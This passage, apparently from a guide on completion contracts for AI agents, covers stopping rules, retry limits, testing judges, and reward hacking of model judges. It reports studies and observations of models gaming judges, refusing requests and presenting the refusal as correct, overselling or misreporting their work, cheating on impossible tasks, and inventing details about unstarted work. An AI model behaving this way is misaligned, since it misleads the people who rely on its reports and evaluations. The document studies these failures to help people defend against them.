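A fixed budget ends the run after a set number of drafts, hours or dollars. This requires no judge, but the stopping point doesn't depend on quality. With a budget of 30 drafts, the agent writes 28 more after an excellent second draft, and it stops at the 30th even if that is the first to show promise.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed stopping at the first result that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Simon (1978) explains in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that the searcher forms an idea of how good a result to look for and takes the first one that meets it. The editor in Task B could set the bar at the weakest story in her last issue. Simon notes that people raise their bar when good options are plentiful and lower it when they are scarce. The editor might also lower hers after ten poor drafts, but the agent would need her approval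 to lower it, as with any other loosening of the contract.

The third rule is to stop when another draft probably wouldn't be worth the effort. Simon worked out a version of this rule in 1956 for someone selling a house, but he thought it was too demanding for real decision makers, who would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex for them. A good-enough bar avoids those estimates, but someone still has to decide how high to set it, and the third rule provides a way to calculate that.

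### What another draft is worth

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of the problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher named Pandora faces closed boxes with unknown rewards. She pays a fee to open each box and keeps only the best reward. Each box has a reservation price, the reward in hand at which she would be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. If the boxes are all alike, she should stop once she finds a reward above their common reservation price.

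For the story, opening a box means writing and judging a draft. Suppose the quality of each draft is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other drafts were like. Each draft costs c, measured on the same scale as quality. If the best draft so far has quality z, a new draft of quality x helps only if x is above z, and then it adds x − z. The expected gain is

∫ (x − z) dx, from x = z to x = 1, which equals (1 − z)² / 2

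The agent should continue while this is more than c, so the bar z solves

(1 − z)² / 2 = c

If c = 0.02, then (1 − z)² = 0.04, so z = 0.8. One draft in five reaches 0.8, so the agent writes five drafts on average.

To choose c, the editor has to decide how much quality is worth in dollars. If a perfect story is worth $500 more to her than a worthless one, c = 0.02 means that each draft costs $10, including the time spent judging it. If a draft costs $40, c is 0.08, the bar falls to 0.6, and the agent writes 2.5 drafts on average.

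The table compares this bar with other rules when c is 0.02:

| Rule | Average number of drafts | Average quality of the chosen draft | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write six drafts and take the best | 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Take the first draft of at least 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Take the first draft of at least 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Take the first draft of at least 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

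Six is the best fixed number of drafts in this example, but it does worse than the bar of 0.8 because the agent can't stop after a good second draft or continue after six bad ones. An editor who insists on near perfection does worst, even though she ends up with the best story.

A contract still needs a maximum number of drafts. With a limit of ten, the best bar remains 0.8, but about 11 percent of runs will reach the limit without a draft that good. In those runs, the best draft has an average quality of 0.73 and the last one averages only 0.40, so the agent should keep every version.

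When the options differ, the best one to try first may not have the highest average value. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20 and takes longer, and it has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Starting with the second gives a slightly higher expected value, 56.3 compared with 55.9, because the company can stop if it succeeds and can still research the first if it fails.

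An editor with one safe pitch and one strange one may therefore want to see the strange one first. It doesn't matter much how badly it might fail, because she can throw it away.

### Where drafts differ from boxes

Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic. Pandora learns nothing about one box from opening another, and she can't abandon a box halfway through.

Revisions break the first assumption. A revised story usually keeps its premise, so if the premise is weak, ten revisions may all be weak. A revision can also be better than a fresh draft because it corrects faults that somebody has pointed out. The formula could therefore make the agent stop too late or too early. It works better when the agent writes each new story without seeing the old ones, though even those stories may not be independent, because language models often return to the same ideas.

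The agent also doesn't know how good its drafts tend to be. Suppose that average quality is still 0.5 and a draft still costs 0.02, but quality has no upper limit. Most drafts are mediocre and a few are superb, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. With an average quality of μ, the bar becomes

z = μ ln(μ / c)

which is about 1.6. Only one draft in 25 is that good, so the agent should write 25 drafts on average instead of five. The average and the cost are the same as before, and the whole difference comes from the rare superb drafts, which are hard to learn about from a small sample.

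Searchers can learn the distribution of options as they go. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applied the idea to language models. After each answer, the method estimates a stopping threshold from the scores so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, so that a few unlucky answers don't end the search too soon. It stops when the best score exceeds this raised threshold. On two standard sets of prompts, it matched the scores from generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15 to 35 percent fewer.

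*BEACON* (2025) describes a similar method that keeps sampling while the expected gain is worth the extra computation. It samples longer when its estimates are more uncertain. Both methods treat answers as independent, and Kalayci and colleagues also assume a judge that always gives the same answer the same score. The savings show that a flexible rule can reach the same score with less computation, but not that a reader would like the result.

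A contract can tell the agent to stop when continuing isn't worthwhile, but it is safer if the contract also states the penalty for each extra step, or if software calculates how sure the agent must be before it stops. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested how well language models make this kind of decision. In a toy version, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box shrinks the prize to a fraction γ of its value. The agent should guess once it is more than γ sure of a box, so if γ is 0.9 it needs to be more than 90 percent sure. Even small models could reason about this trade-off, but models struggled in two more realistic tasks when they had no help with the penalties.

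Judging is often the largest part of the cost. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026), which applies Weitzman's rule to choosing among AI models, discusses a variant in which Pandora may take a box without opening it. She saves the fee, but the box may be worth less than she expected. Similarly, the editor could let the agent revise an early draft without paying a judge to score it first, though she wouldn't print a story that nobody had read.

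In Task C, the commissioner keeps all the useful finds, so the agent shouldn't stop just because it has found one good letter. Suppose that reading a batch of 100 letters costs $10 and each useful find is worth $40 to her. Another batch is worth reading if she expects at least one find in every four batches. Recent batches are a fair guide to the next one only if the agent reads the letters in random order. If it reads one family's papers at a time, four batches without a find may only mean that this family's papers contain little of use. The calculation also undervalues letters that are useful only in combination.

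### The best score is partly luck

The calculations so far assume that the judge knows each draft's quality. With an imperfect judge, the highest-scoring draft is usually a good one that the judge also happened to overrate.

Let a draft's score be s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the judge's error. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score among ten drafts is about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2 above average. But half the variance in the scores comes from error, so the true quality of that draft is only about 1.1 above average.

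More generally, if σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error, the part of the apparent lead that is real is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

As an agent writes more drafts, the top-scoring one tends to be better, but its score also overstates its quality by more. The top-scoring draft of 100 appears 3.5 standard deviations better than average but is actually 1.8 better. If four judges with independent errors score each of the original ten drafts and the agent averages their scores, the top-scoring draft's true advantage over the average draft rises from 1.1 to about 1.4 standard deviations. Scoring each draft four times with the same model may help much less, because the model can repeat the same mistake.

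This affects when to stop as well as which draft to choose. An agent that stops at the first draft above the bar will often stop at one that scored high by luck. If the editor wants a draft that is truly 1.1 standard deviations above average, she should expect to need a score of about 2.2 from this judge.

One remedy is for the first judge to pick a shortlist and a fresh judge, who hasn't seen the scores, to choose the winner. If the editor also needs an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, a third judge should score it, because the fresh judge's favourite may also owe its place partly to a lucky score. The shortlist should draw from every version, not just the latest ones. The engineer who ran Anthropic's web design experiment regularly preferred a page from the middle of the run.

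### Guaranteeing that the run stops

A stopping rule that depends on quality may never take effect, so every contract also needs a hard limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove how much work such limits allow. Each stage in their software has a worker, a check and a maximum number of attempts. When a later stage fails, it can send the work back to an earlier one for repair, which restores the attempts for that stage and everything after it. If stage v allows m_v attempts and the whole run allows R rounds of repair, the total number of attempts is at most

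(R + 1) · Σ m_v

If the agent gets three attempts at the story's pitch, four at the opening and five at the full draft, and the same again in each of two repair rounds, it can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The editor can calculate this limit before the run starts.

The proof depends on a single repair limit for the whole run. Each attempt uses up some of the current round's allowance. A repair refills that allowance but uses up one of the R rounds, which nothing can refill. If each stage had its own repair limit, two stages could keep sending work back to each other forever without either reaching its limit.

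Their time limit works in a similar way. If the contract allows the worker two hours and reserves 15 minutes of that for a handover, drafting ends after 1 hour and 45 minutes, which leaves the worker time to note what it tried and which drafts are worth reading. A final check may still run past the two hours, because cutting it off would leave no verdict. In the released software, a check can take as long as the worker's whole allowance, so a two-hour task can take up to four hours.

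A limit in the contract may have no effect on the run. In one set of 69 example loops, every loop declared a time limit, but the software checked it only between attempts, so one loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. When the researchers fixed this, they found that 65 of the loops had allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although real agents typically took 48 seconds for a single turn.

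Their software can also halt a loop after a set number of attempts without progress. In their tests, a worker that got nothing done stopped after three attempts instead of ten. An agent revising a story changes the text every time, so the contract would have to define progress as a new best score. Three drafts without a new best are weak evidence that the agent is stuck. If the agent has written n independent drafts, the chance that none of the next w is a new best is n / (n + w). After five drafts, the chance that none of the next three is a new best is 5/8, or about 63 percent.

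All these proofs assume that each attempt and each check eventually ends. DONE is meaningful only if the agent also cannot change the check, and the check examines the work itself without reading the agent's account of it. Under those conditions, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that every DONE follows a recorded pass, but they don't claim that the work deserved to pass. Their repaired checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but accepted 23.3 percent of work damaged in new ways.

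Their checks are mechanical, even for prose. One counts a text as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words, which they admit is only a stand-in. The software accepts a model judge only alongside a mechanical check, and the work must pass both. Adding even a flawed judge therefore can't increase false acceptances, but it can increase false rejections. This guarantee is weak for Task B, because the mechanical check could be little more than a word count, and the judge would then have to provide nearly all the protection against a dull story.

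### Using up the budget and stopping early

One objection to budgets is that they encourage agents to use them up. An agent told it has thirty drafts may treat thirty as the target and keep making unnecessary changes.

The research projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran showed both this fault and its opposite. One agent spent nearly all its money before it began writing, while two others narrowed their search early and left most of theirs unspent. The amount an agent spends doesn't show whether it stopped at the right time.

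The contract should treat the budget as a ceiling, with most runs ending earlier because the work meets the quality bar. The agent should be able to see the budget, because it can't plan without knowing what it has left. In Claude Code, for example, Claude reports its progress each turn towards any turn or time limit in the goal, according to Anthropic. The contract can also divide the budget in advance, so that experiments or early drafts can't use up what the agent needs for the final version.

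Requiring a minimum number of drafts protects against stopping early, and it can do so with little loss. In the example with a bar of 0.8, suppose the agent has to write at least three drafts even if the first one passes. The average number of drafts rises from 5 to about 5.6, but quality minus cost falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, because the extra drafts are sometimes better than the one that passed. The minimum is worth that loss if the judge might otherwise accept a lucky first draft.

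The minimum should be a number of different attempts rather than a length of time. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum exploration time, but one of their agents still settled on an approach within hours. For the story, the contract could require openings based on three different premises before the agent develops any of them. For the letters, it could require a sample from every decade before the agent follows one trail.

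## What happens when agents work to please the judge

The calculation for the best-scoring draft assumed that a judge's errors are random, but that assumption fails when the agent writes each new draft in response to the last score. If a judge overrates long descriptions, an agent may add more of them every round until the story drags, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, just by following the judge's comments.

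### Training on a judge and revising for one

A judge can shape an agent's work through training or revision. In training, usually reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and software adjusts the model so that answers like the best-scoring ones become more likely. After many thousands of scores, the model has habits that carry over to every later task.

In revision, the agent writes a draft, reads the judge's scores and comments, and writes another, as Anthropic's generator did with the museum website. The model stays the same, so the judge's feedback affects only that piece of work.

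A completion contract with a judge pressures the agent to revise. Most of the recent measurements come from training, so they are only indirect evidence about such contracts.

### Five rounds on a college essay

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied revision with 23 personal essays from college applications. Over five rounds, one copy of a model edited each essay while another copy scored it and suggested improvements. Three people then scored each version with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions or comments.

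With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after the first round or fell.

A copy of the model that read one essay at a time gave scores close to the people's, so the model wasn't simply too generous. The gap between the judge's scores and the people's appeared when author and judge had seen the same earlier versions and comments, and was no longer statistically significant when they had seen different amounts of this history. It was also smaller with GPT-4.

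Both models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to have a judge that hasn't seen the earlier drafts make the final decision. Claude Code's evaluator, by contrast, reads the whole conversation, though it is usually a different model from the worker.

One round of feedback may carry less risk. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list and wrote advice, and a model then revised its answer once. Average scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. A separate model graded the final answers, so pleasing the first judge could not by itself raise a score, but no people checked the answers.

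*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case between revision and training, in which software repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, and the software changed the instructions so that every answer contained them. Scores rose, although the change added nothing of substance. The model hadn't changed, but any later task that used those instructions would have had the same fault.

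### A judge that gives credit too easily

The most detailed evidence on training comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 92 percent of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

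The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never affected training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just started to give credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If an answer gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. This measure is cautious because a criterion counts toward the rate only if every panel judge rejects it.

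| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The same problem appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical test, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

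The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, credited what an answer implied but never stated, and accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. A story judge would make the first mistake if it gave full credit for the reason the sister left when the rubric also required a sign that her brother knew. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

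Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the panel is also made of models. Individual panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, so the comparison is reasonable, but all three models could make the same mistakes.

### A rubric that leaves something out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse work if the rubric omits something important. To separate this fault from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

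The panel also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding faults or getting facts right. During training, the model's success rate on the first kind of criterion rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its rate on the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

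The researchers didn't test whether changing the rubrics would fix the problem, so the imbalance is only a plausible cause. A shortage of criteria about faults is hard to avoid, because an editor can list five things she wants in a story more easily than every way it could be tedious. A rubric for Task B with criteria for a vivid setting, a subplot and a twist, but none for whether each scene is needed, would reward an agent for adding scenes.

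She could add a few criteria for faults she has seen before and ask the judge to rate the story overall before it sees the rubric. If the rubric score rises while the overall rating falls, the agent may be meeting the criteria in ways that make the story worse.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly what a judge overrates or when a model begins to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias themselves. One judge gave an ordinary score and another detected a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer by its own author. The training score was

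ordinary score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. The model learned only from the total, while the researchers could see both parts.

The experiments covered four biases on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model found the feature that earned the bonus, and its training score kept rising while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to find.

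The model found a bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it found a preference for certain words around step 116, but took until about step 478 to find a preference for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. This makes reward hacking harder to spot, because the features a model picks up first are ones a reader would also associate with good work.

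Training with the unbiased judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A test judged by another model could miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test of this kind, the self-praising model trained on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

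They also built an agent that searches training logs for the moment when this behaviour begins. It has known starting points to aim for only because the biases were planted. A commissioner can't inspect a judge's hidden preferences this way, but she can record a separate score for each criterion and see which criteria account for the gains.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to please with superficial changes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks without checkable answers. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to train other models.

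With judges that gave a score immediately, training scores rose while the standard judge's scores fell, as usual. Giving those judges rubrics didn't solve the problem. With judges that reasoned first, the standard judge's scores rose too, but when the researchers read the answers, they saw that this apparent success was misleading.

The models had learned to refuse the request and present the refusal as the correct response. This earned high scores from the standard judge and also on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. In the creative writing part, a small Llama model's answers beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time and ranked above those of much stronger models. The researchers had already added a rule to the judges' instructions against answers designed to win high scores.

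Arena-Hard compares answers in pairs, so using comparisons instead of scores didn't prevent the failure. An editor who had asked for a story would have noticed immediately that she hadn't received one.

### What training results say about one story

The rates from these experiments don't apply to a single piece of work. Each of Scale AI's medical runs went through about 12,500 questions five times, so the model had far more chances to find a judge's weaknesses than an agent has when it writes ten drafts of a story. The experiments also trained small models, and current agents may respond to feedback differently.

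The faults in the judge and the rubric do carry over from training. A judge that gives credit for a half-met requirement will do so whether it is grading a training answer or a draft, and a rubric with no criterion for boredom won't penalize a boring story in either case. An agent under a contract can also read the judge's comments, and often the rubric, which it usually can't do in training, so it may need far fewer attempts to learn what the judge likes. Pan and colleagues needed only five rounds to see a gap, but nobody has measured how quickly it appears with today's agents on long creative work.

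### Work that looks better than it is

Habits from training can also affect a run before its judge gives any feedback. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models often try to appear successful. In his experience, they oversell their work, play down problems and stop early, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. On writing and conceptual work, he finds they often barely seem to try. He suspects training rewarded work that looked good to a grader, although he doesn't think the models are following a deliberate plan to deceive.

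A separate reviewer helped him, but some agents described their work in ways that convinced reviewers they had achieved things they hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. He also noticed that reviewers judged a project somewhat worse if it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on, which is close to what happens in a contract with a judge in the loop.

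Nearly all of this comes from his own observations, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks with little supervision. He estimates that tailored instructions and reviews solved about 80 percent of one problem and half of another, but these figures are impressions. In the clearest measurement he cites, which is Anthropic's, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when the instructions clearly told it not to.

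Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. He thought something similar would very likely persist on work where even experts disagree about quality. Newer models have since replaced the ones he used.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee accepted the description and said it had changed their view of how common the problem is. They objected that readers could miss the good news, which is that the models seem to follow simple habits, don't scheme against their developers, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed but thought the good news should change people's expectations less.

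If the employee is right, a commissioner can learn a lot by asking the agent directly which parts of the task it didn't finish. Greenblatt found that this usually got an honest answer. But another commenter cited a case in which Mythos Preview invented technical details when the user asked about the delay on a subtask it had never started.

Another reply was that lack of ability may be the more serious problem. A model could try hard, believe its work is good and still be wrong, and its mistakes would be harder to notice than laziness. In Task B, an agent with no urge to impress anyone could still hand in a dull story. Several people also reported that Opus 4.7, released days after the essay, was better, particularly at finishing the whole task.

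The head of a security company said that when agents found no security problems in a customer's code, they tended to report trivial ones. In Task C, an agent that finds nothing in a box of letters may likewise report the rainy Tuesdays as a discovery, especially if the judge gives credit for each find.

### Would a better judge be enough?

A better judge helps. In Scale AI's experiments, the strong judge kept exploitation from growing, and overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak judge. Spending more on the judge is most justified when the rubric is sound but the judge misapplies it.

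That case assumes the main problem is the judge's mistakes rather than an omission in the rubric. A better judge without a rubric might notice something the rubric left out, but the commissioner would have to decide how to weigh its general opinion against the criteria she wrote herself.

The judge must also stay accurate when agents shape their work to please it, and accuracy on ordinary work doesn't establish that it will. After training, Liu and colleagues' reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how closely they matched the standard judge on a fixed set of answers, but models trained against one kind of judge behaved completely differently from models trained against the other.

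A better judge can't make up for missing evidence either, such as letters the agent's report leaves out. Greenblatt's reviewers had a related problem when they relied on the agent's own description. Giving the judge the archive, or at least the record of which letters the agent opened, may help more than replacing the judge.

Finally, the commissioner has to know that the new judge is better for her task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80 percent of a small set of examples, but the same judge matched only 51.9 percent on the full set. Similarly, an editor who adjusts her judge until it agrees with her about ten stories could find that it disagrees with her about others.

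### Hiding or changing the criteria

An agent can't write directly to a criterion it doesn't know. The editor could tell the agent that the plot must make sense but withhold the specific questions she will use to check this, such as whether the train times fit. Hiding a real requirement, such as the word limit, would only cause false rejections.

Hiding the criteria becomes less effective when the agent gets repeated feedback. In Scale AI's experiments, the model never saw the rubrics during training but still learned to satisfy them from the scores. Hidden criteria are therefore most useful in a final check whose results don't go back to the agent. If the story fails and the agent learns why, the editor needs new questions for the next attempt.

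*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. The method scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair, and the final evaluation uses the full rubric.

They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the results on different sets of questions. Dropout improved the scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The largest gain came from the biggest model on science questions:

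| Share of the rubric dropped | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Scores fell sharply after their peak in all three runs. Dropout made the fall smaller, but stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But finding that point required the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

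In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once and used another model to judge quality, so small differences may be noise.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a vivid setting and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises that chance to 50 percent, and this improved the results further.

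Yang and colleagues tested the method only in training. A contract could use a random half of the rubric in each round of revision, but the agent would still have the comments from earlier rounds. After three rounds, those comments would have covered an average of 10.5 out of 12 criteria. Random selection might still stop the agent from perfecting one feature at the expense of the rest, as long as the final check covers every criterion.

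### Unrelated judges and human spot checks

Using several judges protects against an agent that has learned one judge's taste, as long as the other judges don't share that taste. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad drafts. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1 percent of bad drafts. But if half of each judge's errors are on the same drafts, which can happen even with judges from different companies, all three will accept at least 5 percent.

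Requiring all three judges to agree also means rejecting more good drafts. If each one independently rejects 10 percent of good drafts, together they will reject about 27 percent. To reject fewer, one judge can comment on the drafts and a fresh one, from a different company, can make the final decision.

Human spot checks can catch faults that all the models share. For the story, the editor can read an early draft and the latest one without knowing which is which. If she prefers the early draft while the judge's scores have risen, she should stop the revisions and correct the rubric. The comparison takes her half an hour, and she can act on it without first explaining what went wrong.

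For the letters, she can pick claims at random from the finished report and read the letters they cite. If 4 of 40 claims misinterpret their letters, checking five will reveal at least one mistake 43 percent of the time, and checking ten will do so 70 percent of the time. The agent shouldn't know in advance which claims she will check. She should also open a few letters that the report doesn't mention, because an agent working to make a good impression has no reason to cite the ones it misunderstood or skipped.

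## How to test a completion contract before relying on it

A commissioner can test a contract before the agent starts work by applying it to pieces whose quality she already knows and counting the wrong verdicts. This exposes many of the faults in a judge or rubric that spot checks would reveal only later.

### The contract as a classifier

A contract sorts work into two groups, accepted and refused, so she can test it like any other classifier. Call a piece fit if she should accept it and unfit if she shouldn't. Then

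false-acceptance rate = unfit pieces accepted / all unfit pieces

false-rejection rate = fit pieces refused / all fit pieces

She needs both rates, because a contract that refuses everything never accepts bad work, and one that accepts everything never refuses good work.

How far she can trust a verdict of "done" also depends on how often the agent's drafts are fit. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 drafts are fit, and that the contract accepts 5 percent of unfit drafts and rejects 20 percent of fit ones. It accepts 16 fit drafts and 4 unfit ones, so one accepted draft in five is unfit. If a weaker agent wrote only 5 fit drafts in 100, more than half of the drafts accepted under the same contract would be unfit.

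A test of a completion contract should include the agent's own failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a check accepts the errors the agent makes. For example, a judge that spots clumsy prose well could still miss the smooth, predictable prose that this agent writes.

### Building the test set

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested programs that models had written to check other agents' work. For each of 222 tasks they assembled a reference solution, correct variants of it, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the check. Open-ended work has no reference solution, but an editor can follow the same pattern for Task B:

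| Kind of piece | Where it comes from | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good stories of different kinds | Back issues: a ghost story, a comedy, a story told in letters | Accept |
| Competent but dull stories | The agent's own drafts that she would turn down | Refuse |
| Unfinished stories | Good stories with a scene or the ending removed | Refuse |
| Polished stories with a serious flaw | Good stories with a planted contradiction | Refuse |

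The first row tests whether the contract accepts only one kind of story. The third can use a simple method from *Help Me Write a Story*, in which Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged each of 326 very short stories in three ways, by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Readers might not notice one sentence missing from a 3,000-word story, so the editor should cut a whole scene.

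*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes how to plant a contradiction in a story without spoiling the prose. A model picks a fact from the first act, such as that the brother can't swim, and rewrites the story as if the opposite were true. The researchers then join the original first act to the rewritten later ones, so a brother who can't swim rescues his sister from the river. At least three people checked each result, and only about 70 percent of the planted flaws passed, so the editor should also check the ones she plants. Models from early 2025 did little better than guessing at finding such flaws in stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words. Newer models may do better, and this test would show whether her judge does.

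A few pieces of obvious junk are also worth adding to the test. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that submissions consisting of a single symbol or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning got past Llama-3-70B, an older model, 81 percent of the time on average, and past OpenAI's o1 6 percent of the time.

The editor should then remove one condition from the contract at a time and rerun the test. If no verdict changes, either the condition does nothing or the test set contains no piece that would show its effect.

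A small test set can't establish a low error rate. If a contract accepts none of 20 unfit stories, the upper limit on its false-acceptance rate is still about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it accepts none of 60, the limit falls to about 5 percent. But if those 60 are divided equally among the three unfit kinds, each kind has only 20 stories, so the limit for each is still 14 percent.

### When the labellers disagree

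The error rates are only as reliable as the labels. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), experts who applied one set of creative writing tests to stories had an average kappa of 0.41, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, with individual tests ranging from 0.27 to 0.66. *CreativityPrism* (2025) dropped story writing from its human grading because annotators found it too subjective. Rashkin and colleagues' readers barely agreed on whether a model was right when it called a story perfect, scoring 0.15 on the same scale.

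Disagreement limits the score any contract can get. If a share p of suitable editors would accept a story, a single verdict can match a randomly chosen editor with a probability of at most

max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose all editors agree on half the stories in a test set and split two to one on the rest. Even the best possible contract would match a randomly chosen editor's labels only 83 percent of the time. A contract that scored 80 percent would be close to that maximum, and one that scored 95 percent on a single editor's labels would probably be fitted to that editor's habits.

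Having only a few labellers also makes this ceiling look too high. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels. Suppose editors in general split evenly on a story. Three editors picked at random will all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the estimated ceiling will average 75 percent when the true one is 50 percent.

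When labellers disagree, the usual practice is to take the majority verdict as correct and discard the rest. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking each labeller to mark every verdict they would find reasonable. A labeller could mark a strange but well-made story as both "accept" and "refuse", and neither verdict would count as a plain error. In their test on toxic comments, the judge selected using the usual practice performed 34 percent worse than the one selected using their method.

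If the contract names one editor as the judge, her own consistency matters more than whether other editors agree with her. To measure it, she can relabel 20 stories after a month without looking at her old labels. If she changes 3 of the 20, and her slips are random, about 8 percent of her labels differ from her settled opinion, so even someone who judged every story by that opinion would match only about 92 percent of her labels. The other editors' labels are still useful because they show which stories are a matter of taste.

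### Twenty chances to be wrong

A contract that does well on separate stories can still fail often in a loop that checks after every turn. For a judge that wrongly accepts 5 percent of unfit work and a story that stays unfit for 20 turns, the earlier formula for repeated checks gives

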